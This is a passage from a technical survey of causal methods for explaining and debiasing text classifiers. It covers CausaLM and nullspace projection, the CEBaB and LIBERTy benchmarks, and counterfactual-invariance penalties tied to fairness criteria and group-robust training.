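| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates for adjectives are within 7% of the measured effects. For gender and race, the absolute error never exceeds 0.039, but the relative errors can be large. The estimate for balanced gender is 45% too high, and the one for balanced race is more than three times the measured effect. An auditor would still learn correctly whether a classifier depends heavily on race, but could be misled about whether the effect is close to zero, because the confidence interval for balanced race (0.038 to 0.054) excludes the measured 0.014.

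The raw comparison does much worse on adjectives. In the balanced reviews, it suggests that adjectives hardly matter, although deleting them changes the output by 0.397. Its figure for race in the balanced data may be a misprint, since the published interval has a lower bound of 0.02 and an upper bound of 0.014.

Another common measure compares a classifier's accuracy on each label between texts with and without the concept. For gender, this gap is 0.003 in both the balanced and the aggressive data, but the measured effect of gender more than doubles from the balanced data to the aggressive data. A classifier can be equally accurate for men and women and still change its output when the gender in a text changes.

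Nobody can automatically delete a topic from a review, so there is no measured effect to compare the estimates with. Feder and colleagues instead checked whether making the model forget a topic changed its predictions most where that topic is common. In the balanced data, forgetting the book topic changed predictions by 0.131 on book reviews and 0.034 on electronics reviews. The change is larger on book reviews, as expected, but this check can't show whether either number is the right size.

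### Differences between separately trained classifiers

The method overestimates the effects of gender and race in five of six cases, and the relative error is largest where the true effect is smallest. Ordinary variation between separately trained classifiers would produce this pattern, because the estimator counts that variation as an effect.

The published intervals reflect differences between texts, so they do not cover variation between training runs. The paper lists only one random seed, 212, and the experimenters did not tune the training settings because there were so many runs. Their tables of estimates omit the comparison between the original encoder and one that had only continued its masked-word training, but they report that comparing this second encoder with the altered one gave results very similar to the published ones. Extra training on reviews is therefore an unlikely explanation,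 but this comparison still involves two separately trained classifiers. Training the original classifier several times with different seeds and applying the same formula to pairs of copies would show how large an estimate arises by chance.

The match between the effects of removing and switching a concept is also weaker evidence than it seems. For gender and race, CausaLM removes the concept, while the measured effect comes from switching it. When both values are equally common, removal should have about half the effect of switching, as in the earlier example, provided the classifier is otherwise unchanged. That would give estimates of 0.043 for balanced gender and 0.007 for balanced race, but the reported estimates are 0.125 and 0.046. On the same assumption, the estimate for aggressive race should be about 0.17, so the reported estimate may be close to the measured 0.345 partly by luck.

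Retraining can also change how a classifier uses the other information in a text. Suppose the original classifier gives an angry sentence a 0.7 probability of anger if it is about a man and 0.5 if it is about a woman. A classifier trained without access to gender might learn to rely more on the emotion word and give both versions 0.9. Switching the gender changes the original classifier's score by 0.2, but the two classifiers' scores differ by 0.2 on one version and 0.4 on the other, or 0.3 on average. This average measures the effect of removing gender and retraining, rather than the effect of gender on the original classifier.

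### Why nullspace projection overestimates

INLP works on a finished representation and leaves the encoder alone. Like the removal of word overlap described earlier, it repeatedly deletes the direction that a linear classifier uses to predict the concept. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, each round replaces a representation h with

h − (w·h)w.

A linear classifier may pick a direction that mixes the concept with something correlated with it. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for gender and one for mood, and mood helps predict gender in the training data. The classifier might choose w = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out w changes a difference in gender from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48), which has 60% of the original length. It changes a difference in mood from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.64). Both differences now lie on the same line, so a second round that removes the remaining information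 about gender also removes all the information about mood.

Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates effects because it does not preserve control concepts. The example shows how that could happen, but the explanation fits the results poorly. Gender and race are almost uncorrelated with mood in the balanced data, so a projection that removes race should remove little information about mood. Yet INLP estimates the effect of race in that data at 0.591, when the measured effect is 0.014. The INLP estimates also change little as the correlation increases. From the balanced to the aggressive race data, the measured effect rises by 0.331 and the INLP estimate by only 0.059.

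The comparison changes several things at once. CausaLM's classifier reads the representations of every word in a text and BERT's summary vector for the whole text. The INLP version applies logistic regression to the summary vector only, and its encoder has had no further training. These differences alone could change many predictions. Running the same logistic regression on the summary vector before the projection would separate their effect from that of the projection, but the published comparison doesn't include this run.

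It is also unclear how much control tasks contributed to CausaLM's own results. Feder and colleagues list the control tasks as optional. Their training curves for gender show only a version without one, and they do not specify in their table of gender and race estimates which version they used. If the gender estimates came from the version without a control task, control tasks cannot explain why CausaLM did better than INLP.

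The evidence on topics is clearer because the experiment varied the number of controls. Adding a second control topic lowered the estimate for film reviews from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced data and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle data, but raised it from 0.605 to 0.607 in the aggressive data. The two decreases are consistent with some confounding in the first estimates, but the changes are small enough that they could have come from retraining.

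### Looking for what remains

To test whether the altered encoder had forgotten a concept, Feder and colleagues trained new classifiers, called probes, to predict the concept from the encoder's representations. Some probes were almost perfect with the original encoder. With the altered one, they did only slightly better than chance for gender and adjectives, and somewhat better than that for race and topics. Probes for the control concepts were 2 to 10 percentage points less accurate with the altered encoder.

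Training new probes is a better test than looking at the adversary's own performance, which Elazar and Goldberg had shown to be misleading. But the two results apply only to the kind of probe the experimenters used. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each 1 or −1, which match when a sentence is about a woman and differ when it is about a man. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression can do no better than give every sentence a probability of 0.5, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers is always right.

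There is a precise condition for defeating linear probes. Suppose the average representation μ is the same for every value c of the concept. For any linear classifier with weights w and constant b, and any convex loss ℓ, such as the one that logistic regression minimises,

E[ℓ(w·h + b, c) | c] ≥ ℓ(w·μ + b, c).

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every text the same score, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the text. LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, makes linear erasure exact by making the averages equal. In the example of matching numbers, the averages are already equal, at (0, 0) for both genders, so LEACE would change nothing. Its guarantee would hold, but a non-linear probe would still recover the gender.

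A probe for the forgotten concept can also beat chance by using a correlated concept that the encoder should keep, as with the politician and the adjectives. In the aggressive EEEC data, the correlated concept is mood, which the model needs for the main task.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the main classifier uses the information the probe detects. Abraham and colleagues cite simple analytic examples in which probes give the wrong causal explanation of a model's behaviour. Feder and colleagues recommend probing only as a sanity check, and note that an encoder may lose confounders that nobody thought to test. They also found that, for adjectives and topics, the altered encoder predicted hidden words slightly better than one that had only continued its ordinary training, and for gender it did slightly worse. The adversarial task therefore did not do severe general damage, but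 this check is too coarse to show the loss of a single concept.

### Accuracy when the correlation disappears

A designer may care more about whether the new classifier works when a correlation changes than about the size of an effect. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data.

| Concept removed | Original encoder | More ordinary training | Altered encoder |
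|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Topics | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

These results are the paper's strongest evidence that the method is useful for training. The altered encoder reduced the error rate from 7.6% to 2.9% for gender and raised accuracy by almost 16 percentage points for topics. Reading more of the data does not explain these gains, since ordinary training slightly lowered accuracy every time, as the middle column shows.

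The smallest gain, for adjectives, is 4.3 points, and a single seed doesn't show how much accuracy varies between runs. The comparison also lacks classifiers trained on balanced data, which would show how much of the damage the method repaired. A good result on the balanced data doesn't require complete forgetting, since a classifier that depends half as much on the treated concept as before would also do better.

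### Restaurant reviews edited by people

EEEC's templates make it easy to change one concept, but real sentences are more varied. CEBaB, by Abraham and colleagues, offers a harder test using edited restaurant reviews. The edits concern food, service, ambiance or noise, and five people rated every version. For each edit, the benchmark compares the actual change in a classifier's output with the change an explanation method predicts.

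It uses three distances, which penalise different mistakes. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of two classes by (−0.3, +0.3).

| Predicted change | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (+0.3, −0.3) | 0.85 | 2 | 0 |

The first prediction has the right direction but is too small. The last measure gives a perfect score to the second prediction, which has the right size but the wrong direction.

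The comparison included CausaLM, INLP and a simple baseline. To predict what happens if the food becomes bad, the baseline finds another review with bad food and the same ratings for everything else, and runs the classifier on that review. Abraham and colleagues found that most methods could not beat this baseline.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) reports the best result on each measure among earlier methods, including CausaLM. For a BERT classifier, the lowest straight-line error was 0.74, so CausaLM's error was at least 0.74. The S-Learner matches that figure without access to the classifier's internals. It predicts the ratings for food, service, ambiance and noise, then uses a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from those ratings.

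CEBaB includes edits that switch a rating and edits that remove it, but CausaLM gives the same estimate for both. A poor score on CEBaB is therefore partly due to a mismatch between what CausaLM estimates and what CEBaB measures. CausaLM's good results on adjectives came from a test in which the edit removed the concept, as CausaLM does.

### Learning to imitate the edited text

Wu and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier instead of removing a concept. The copy, called a causal proxy model, predicts how the original would respond if the concept had another value. They trained it on pairs of reviews that differ in one concept. Given only the first review, the copy must reproduce the original's output on that review and predict the original's output on the second.

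One version of the method gives the copy the new value by adding a special token to the review, with a meaning such as "food becomes negative". The other version reserves part of the hidden representation for each concept, which in BERT is a block of 192 numbers in the tenth layer. To make the food negative, it replaces the food block with the one computed from another review in which the food is negative. Since the block is the copy's only source of information about the new value, training pushes the copy to store its information about food there.

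With human-edited pairs, both versions had a straight-line error of 0.45 on BERT, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Adding human edits to the S-Learner's training reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73, so the extra data alone did not account for the improvement. Because human edits are expensive, Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with an existing one that had the desired ratings, which gave the token version an error of 0.63.

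They also prompted GPT-3 with examples of human edits, asked it to write the edited review, and ran the original classifier on the result. For a GPT-2 classifier, this method had an error of 0.43, against 0.41 for the hidden-state proxy. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the GPT-3 method had the lower error, 0.49 against 0.54. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

A proxy can also replace the classifier it imitates, which would give a designer a classifier in which she can change one concept at a time. On BERT, the hidden-state version trained with human edits had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the original. In a sample review, the words that mattered through the noise block included "loud", and those that mattered through the service block included "friendly" and "waiter". But "delicious" also mattered through the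 service block, so the separation was not complete.

### Changes outside the named concepts

Control tasks protect the concepts a designer lists, but an intervention on a language model can also affect text unrelated to them. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) measured such side effects by asking what an existing text would have been if the altered model had written it.

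A language model gives each possible next word a score and then samples one. An equivalent procedure adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the word with the highest total. This makes the model a structural causal model, so the method can compute a counterfactual in the standard three steps. It infers noise that could have produced the original text, alters the model, and generates the text again with the same noise.

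Suppose the original scores are 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", and the noise is 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "Rome". The totals are 2.1 and 1.5, so the model writes "Paris". If an intervention changes the scores to 1 and 3, the same noise gives totals of 1.1 and 3.5, so the model writes "Rome". Where an intervention doesn't change the scores, the same noise gives the same word. Any difference in an unrelated sentence is therefore a side effect of the intervention, not a result of resampling.

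The experimenters gave GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and generated up to 25 further tokens, which are words or parts of words. Of the several interventions they then applied, the most precise was MEMIT, a method for editing single facts, which they used to make the models place the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand. Even after these edits, the counterfactual sentences differed from the originals by 10–15% in normalised edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Shifting the model's representations of gender or its tendency towards truthfulness caused larger changes, as did instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions. In one case, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

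Even the intended change was unreliable. Of the counterfactuals for 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome. Some also changed other details. One original sentence said that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, while its counterfactual credited Pope Hadrian in 1108. This may be a fault of the edit, or the model may associate Rome with popes. Changing the city could legitimately change whatever the city causes, so a designer needs the causal diagram to decide which differences are errors.

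The test's numbers are hard to apply to a classifier for two reasons. Each generated word affects all the later ones, so a tiny change in scores can alter the rest of a sentence, whereas a classifier produces a single output. Gumbel noise is also only one way to produce the same sampling probabilities, and another choice could give different counterfactuals. The general lesson for CausaLM is to test the altered encoder on texts and tasks unrelated to the treated or control concepts.

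### Benchmarks with a known diagram

CEBaB has only four concepts, none of which causes another, so it cannot test whether a method separates direct from total effects. Toker and colleagues designed LIBERTy so that some concepts cause others. Its three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. A language model writes both versions of each text using the same writer's persona and the same template, based on a real text, to keep other details fixed.

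They also introduced a measure called order-faithfulness, for methods whose scores have no natural units. Suppose changing a candidate's education raises the probability of a "qualified" prediction by 0.30, and changing her race raises it by 0.05. A method that scores the two changes 6 and 2 ranks them correctly, and one that scores them 2 and 6 does not. The measure repeats this comparison for pairs of changes and for each class. It ignores the sizes of the scores, so 6 and 5.9 would also pass.

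The methods tested on five models included linear erasure. The matching method that did best overall compared texts using the representations of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. This agrees with CEBaB, where a simple matching baseline was already hard to beat. All the methods left considerable room for improvement.

The benchmark also shows that fine-tuned classifiers can track the effects of concepts built into the data, including demographic ones. Some general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, hardly responded to demographic concepts. Toker and colleagues think that training after the initial language modelling may be responsible. If a designer wants a prediction to ignore race, fine-tuning on biased data may therefore introduce a dependence that the general-purpose model largely lacked.

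LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact only relative to its own text-generation process, which includes the language model. With the persona, template and noise fixed, and no random sampling, each set of concept values always produces the same text. But changing one value in the prompt could still change how the model phrases unrelated sentences, as the Louvre examples suggest. The benchmark would count the classifier's response to the new phrasing as part of the concept's effect.

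## Independence penalties matched to the direction of cause

Benchmarks such as CEBaB and LIBERTy have two versions of each text, but an ordinary dataset has only one. A hospital's records contain the note a doctor wrote about a depressed patient, but not the one they would have written if the patient had not been depressed. Veitch and colleagues therefore found a consequence of counterfactual invariance that an engineer can check without edited texts. An invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of the unwanted concept, either overall or among texts with the same label, and the causal diagram determines which. An engineer can then add a penalty to the training loss that pushes the model towards the right kind of independence.

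The method requires a value of the concept for every training text, but a proxy will do. For example, a review's star rating can stand in for its sentiment.

### Reading the condition off the diagram

An invariant model uses only the unaffected part of the text, meaning the part that the concept Z does not cause. If the unaffected part is independent of Z, so is every prediction computed from it. The task is therefore to find when the diagram implies this independence.

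In the star-rating task, the label causes the text, and a dashed line joins Rating and Genre. If a hidden cause is responsible for the dashed line, one path from the unaffected part to the genre is:

Unaffected part ← Rating ← hidden cause → Genre

This path transmits association. If romantic comedies receive higher ratings, their reviews contain more praise, even if the genre causes none of it. Holding the rating fixed blocks the path, and it does the same if selection is responsible for the dashed line. The remaining path runs through the part of the text that both rating and genre affect. That part is a collider, so the path transmits nothing as long as nobody conditions on it. An invariant model's predictions therefore satisfy

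f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that among reviews with the same rating, the predictions have the same distribution for every genre.

In the helpfulness task, the text causes the label, and the product type may be a common cause of sentiment and votes:

Unaffected part → Votes ← Product type → Sentiment

Votes is now a collider, so this path is closed from the start. The same is true of the path that runs through the length and detail of the review. An invariant model's predictions therefore satisfy

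f(X) ⊥ Z

without holding anything fixed. Holding the votes fixed would open both paths. Suppose every book review is enthusiastic, no clothing review is, and half of the reviews of each kind compare the product with an alternative.

| Product | Compares alternatives | Share of all reviews | Chance that readers find it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Yes | 25% | 80% |
| Book | No | 25% | 50% |
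| Clothing | Yes | 25% | 50% |
| Clothing | No | 25% | 20% |

A model that predicts "helpful" whenever a review makes a comparison is invariant to enthusiasm. It predicts "helpful" for half of the enthusiastic reviews and half of the others. Among the reviews that readers did find helpful, however, it does so for 62% of the enthusiastic ones (0.8 out of 1.3) and 71% of the others (0.5 out of 0.7). Requiring independence given the label would therefore penalise this model, even though its predictions don't depend on enthusiasm.

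The theorem also covers data in which the text causes the label and selection, rather than confounding, links the label to the concept. A shop might delete unenthusiastic reviews that get few votes, for example. The dataset then conditions on the variable Selected in this path:

Unaffected part → Votes → Selected ← Sentiment

Holding the votes fixed blocks this path but opens the one through length and detail. Veitch and colleagues therefore require the association to be purely spurious, as it is when no reader cares about a review's length or detail. The predictions then satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

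| Direction | Source of the association | Further condition | What an invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | None | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Text causes label | Confounding only | None | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Text causes label | Selection only | Purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

The theorem gives no condition for data in which the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present.

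### Why one penalty cannot serve both cases

Suppose that 70% of romantic comedies and 30% of horror films have high ratings. In each genre, a classifier recognises 90% of the highly rated films and wrongly predicts a high rating for 10% of the others. It satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y exactly, but it violates f(X) ⊥ Z because it predicts a high rating for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of romantic comedies and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of horror films.

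To close this gap, the classifier would have to treat the genres differently. It could predict a high rating for half the films in each genre if it recognised only 67% of the highly rated romantic comedies and wrongly predicted high ratings for 33% of the poorly rated horror films. This would lower its accuracy from 90% to 74%.

No useful choice of error rates avoids the conflict. If the true-positive rate t and the false-positive rate u are the same in both genres, the share of positive predictions in a genre is u + (t − u) × P(Y = 1 | Z). When the genres have different shares of high ratings, their shares of positive predictions are equal only if t = u, which makes the predictions independent of the rating. A perfect classifier always satisfies the conditional version but fails the unconditional one whenever the label's frequency varies with the concept.

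### Turning the condition into a penalty

To measure how far a model is from independence, Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two numbers or lists of numbers. The Gaussian kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical numbers and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If a and a′ are independent draws from the distribution P, and b and b′ from Q, then

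MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

The distance is large when draws from the same distribution resemble each other more than draws from different ones. Suppose a model scores every enthusiastic review 0.5, and scores half of the other reviews 0 and half 1. Both groups average 0.5, so comparing averages would reveal no difference, but with σ = 0.5 the squared MMD is 1 + 0.57 − 1.21 = 0.35. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which by the definition in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) means that no two different distributions share an average in the space the kernel defines. The MMD is therefore zero only if the distributions are identical.

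For a binary concept and a binary label, the two penalties are:

- **Marginal:** MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))
- **Conditional:** MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1))

The training loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times the penalty. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with values of λ from 0 to 128. They estimated the penalty on each batch of 1,024 texts, using the logarithms of the model's predicted probabilities. They mention that adversarial training could enforce the same independences. The adversary would predict the concept from the model's output and, for the conditional version, the label as well.

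### What happened when the penalties were swapped

The most controlled experiment used 100,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, cut to their first 20 tokens. The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. The experimenters randomly assigned each review a value of Z, which determined whether "the" and "and" ended in "xxxxx" or "yyyyy". They then resampled the reviews until the label matched Z only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training. Reviewers write to explain their ratings, so the label causes the text, and the conditional penalty matches that causal direction.

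Swapping the two endings gives the exact counterfactual version of each review. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy. The lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty also made the predictions less sensitive to the swap, but the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews became very low.

Two further experiments used the star rating as Z, as a proxy for sentiment. In one, the model predicted whether a review had many helpfulness votes, so the text caused the label. In the other, it predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing" (boots, for example, usually aren't), so the product category shaped the text. In both training sets, the positive label applied to 30% of the favourable reviews and 70% of the unfavourable ones. The experimenters tested the models by swapping positive and negative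 adjectives in the reviews.

The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the change of adjectives in both tasks. In the "Clothing" task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. The film example suggests that training with the marginal penalty may teach the model to use sentiment as a correction. When the label is more common at one value of the concept, the model must offset that difference to produce equal shares of positive predictions across values, and it must detect the concept to do so.

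They then tested the models on reviews where the association between label and sentiment had a different strength. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association moved from 0.3 towards its opposite. In the helpfulness task, accuracy was below chance when the value reached 0.8. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like their training set, where the association was still useful.

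The helpfulness result supports the theory less directly than the others. The experimenters controlled the association by setting different thresholds for "many votes" in favourable and unfavourable reviews. The concept, whether a review is favourable, therefore helped to define the label, whereas in the diagram a hidden third variable links the two.

In MNLI, annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The experiment used their habit of negating sentences to make contradictions, and Z recorded whether the second sentence contained one of a small set of negation words. The experiment measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model is least accurate. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal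 penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

Small groups make the conditional penalty hard to estimate. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses a version of MNLI in which only 1,521 training examples, about 0.7%, combine entailment with negation. A batch of 1,024 would contain about seven of them.

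Negation often decides the label in MNLI, so a perfect model would change its answer when someone adds "not" to a sentence, and it would still satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The penalty is useful on this task because it requires less than invariance to negation. The improvement on MNLI therefore does not mean that the model learned to ignore negation.

### The guarantee when the data change

Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about accuracy on new data. They call two datasets causally compatible if they have the same causal diagram and the same frequency of each label, and differ only in the hidden common cause or the selection rule behind the dashed line. For example, a shop might train a model mainly on clothing reviews and later use it on book reviews, with helpful reviews equally common in both.

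The theorem says that the most accurate invariant model on the training data is also the most accurate invariant model on any causally compatible data. It holds if any one of these is true:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the hidden cause adds to the effect of the unaffected part without altering it.

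The proof shows that the relationship between the unaffected part and the label is the same in both datasets. If the label causes the text, Bayes' rule gives P(label | unaffected part) from how often each label produces that part and how common each label is. The diagram fixes one of these quantities and the definition of compatibility fixes the other.

The assumption about label frequencies is essential. Suppose the word "gripping" appears in 60% of reviews with high ratings and 20% of the rest. If half of all ratings are high, a review with the word has a high rating with probability 0.75. If only a fifth are high, the probability is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16) = 0.43. A model trained on the balanced reviews would overestimate this probability in the second case, even though people write the same way in both.

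The additivity condition fails if the confounder changes what the unaffected part means. Suppose book buyers value comparisons with other products and clothing buyers do not. A model could not then learn from clothing data how comparisons affect votes on books, and no penalty could supply that information.

The theorem compares invariant models only with one another, so it does not guarantee that any of them will be accurate. The stronger result about worst-case performance also requires the association to be purely spurious in every case and at least two labels to occur with each value of the concept. The theorem also does not directly apply to the experiments, because it concerns invariant models, while the penalty only encourages a property that invariant models have.

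### Independence without invariance

A model can satisfy the independence condition and still depend on the concept in every prediction. In the table of book and clothing reviews, a model might predict "helpful" for enthusiastic reviews that make a comparison and for unenthusiastic reviews that do not. Half of the enthusiastic reviews and half of the unenthusiastic ones receive that prediction, so the marginal penalty is zero. But changing only the enthusiasm of any review would reverse its prediction.

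Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, analyse the simplest version of this problem, in which a binary variable Z may affect a binary outcome. Each individual's outcome is always 0, always 1, the same as Z, or the opposite of Z. If half of the outcomes are 1 at both values of Z, Z could affect anywhere from none to all of the individuals. If 90% of the outcomes are 0 at both values, Z affects at most 20% of individuals, but this bound comes from how rarely the outcome is 1. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone never give a bound.

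They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects everything the model can see, the only invariant prediction is a constant. This is worrying for text because a writer's enthusiasm could affect any word. There can be exceptions when the causal model has special structure, as with the synthetic reviews. Z changes their text, but removing the endings from "the" and "and" recovers something that Z does not affect. It is an open question how closely real concepts such as tone resemble these removable endings.

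Veitch and colleagues give two other reasons why independence is not enough. The data may lack some values of the concept, or the diagram may omit a common cause of the concept and the text. They also acknowledge that the penalty can remove too much. If product type affected both enthusiasm and how often reviewers compare products, comparisons would be associated with enthusiasm without being caused by it. The marginal penalty would then discourage the model from using comparisons, even though an invariant model may use them.

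### Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration

When Z is a protected attribute, fairness researchers call f(X) ⊥ Z demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y equalised odds. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in every group, and equalised odds requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates. Counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute is counterfactual fairness, so the theorem implies that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on how the data arose.

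Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend this to a two-way equivalence and add a third condition, calibration. A model is calibrated across groups if people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, or Y ⊥ Z | f(X). They match three common sources of bias to the three conditions:

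- **Measurement error: demographic parity.** Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits one.
- **Selection on the label: equalised odds.** Laboratory results exist mainly for people who have a disease or whose socioeconomic status makes testing more likely.
- **Selection on the predictors: calibration.** A bank has repayment data only for its own customers, and people's finances and protected attributes influence whether they choose that bank.

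To test this, they added each bias to an income dataset, using a simulated protected attribute. They built a fair model by averaging an ordinary model's predictions over both values of the attribute. The table shows accuracy on the data without the added bias.

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary model | Fair model | Model trained on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
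| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

In the first two cases, the fair model was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data and more accurate on the original data. Testing only on the biased data would have made fairness seem only to reduce accuracy. In each case, the fair model came within 0.004 of meeting the matching condition and missed the other two conditions by 0.08 to 0.82.

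An engineer could therefore sometimes test for counterfactual fairness using ordinary group statistics. This does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the diagram and none from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption rules out the model that reverses its prediction depending on enthusiasm, because the two halves of its behaviour cancel exactly. Anthis and Veitch also assume that the association is purely spurious and that nothing confounds the protected attribute.

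Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is less safe for a model trained with an independence penalty, because training adjusts the parameters to remove the association, which cancellation can do. The model should therefore still be tested on edited texts.

### A stronger condition and its price

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, give an independence condition that guarantees a weaker form of invariance, in which the distribution of predictions must stay the same for individuals who share the same observed features W. The analyst finds a set S of observed variables that blocks every non-causal path from the concept and W to the label. If the prediction is independent of the concept and W given S, it is invariant in this sense.

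The proof requires that the concept and the observed features together determine the noise term, so that the abduction step has only one possible answer. No data could confirm this assumption, and Quinzan and colleagues argue that any guarantee from observational data needs one about as strong.

The condition is also very restrictive. If a model computes its prediction from the concept, the features and S, and the prediction is independent of the concept and the features given S, then the prediction can depend only on S. In the helpfulness diagram, S is empty, so only a constant prediction satisfies the condition. Quinzan and colleagues therefore try to bring a model closer to the condition without requiring it to hold exactly. They recommend training a model with no penalty, deciding how much accuracy to give up, such as 5%, and then using the largest penalty weight that stays within that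 limit.

Their penalty, the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, is a kernel measure like MMD. It also works for continuous concepts and for several concepts at once, whereas Veitch and colleagues' penalties compare separate groups. Its main drawback is the computation it takes, since estimating it requires repeated regressions. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes an alternative that needs a third as many regressions.

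On simulated data with the two diagrams used by Veitch and colleagues, the methods performed similarly. When the label caused the other features, the stronger condition reduced the variation between counterfactual predictions from 1.88 to 1.48 at the larger of two penalty weights, but raised the squared error from 0.0099 to 0.0137. When the features caused the label, the variation was 0.18 for both. These simulations used a few numerical variables, so they provide little evidence about text.

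### Methods that use groups

Several popular methods need no diagram. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups, usually by label and concept, and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss in group g. It needs the same annotations as the conditional penalty, since someone must record Z for each text. Veitch and colleagues used groups from earlier work on group DRO to evaluate their MNLI models, but did not compare the two methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids these annotations by training a model once and then giving more weight to the examples it got wrong.

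An even simpler method is to balance the data by resampling the examples until every combination of label and concept is equally common. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the whole classifier normally, then retrains only its last layer on balanced groups. This assumes that the earlier layers already represent the features the classifier needs and that the last layer weights them badly.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to help find the groups. The model proposes surface patterns that seem unnecessary for the task, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label. A second check measures how the classifier's probabilities change when a language model edits a pattern out of a text, to test whether the classifier uses that pattern. The programs for the patterns that pass then supply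 the groups for DFR.

This check matters because a correlation in the data may not affect a model. In MNLI, the odds of finding "never" are 2.86 times higher in contradictions than in other pairs. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa relied on six, none of which were associated with contradiction. For sentiment classifiers, the method found no pattern that the models used, and retraining on the candidates did not help.

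Retraining the last layer with the patterns from MNLI raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as DFR with hand-labelled groups. Automatic groups can therefore replace manual ones, at least on this dataset. However, the method now relies on the language model to identify which patterns are unnecessary, and the model's output included negation.

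A diagram can show when balancing groups is a mistake. If the label causes the text, balancing removes the association between label and concept without changing how each combination of the two produces text. If the text causes the label, choosing examples by their labels conditions on a collider. In the table of book and clothing reviews, comparisons are equally common in enthusiastic and unenthusiastic reviews before balancing, but afterward they appear in 45% of the enthusiastic reviews and 55% of the others. Balancing has introduced an association between enthusiasm and comparisons, a feature the model should use.

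### Methods that use environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't need a value of Z for each text. Instead, the engineer divides the data into environments, such as different websites, in which the unwanted association has different strengths. The model should then use only features whose best weighting is the same in every environment. The practical version minimises

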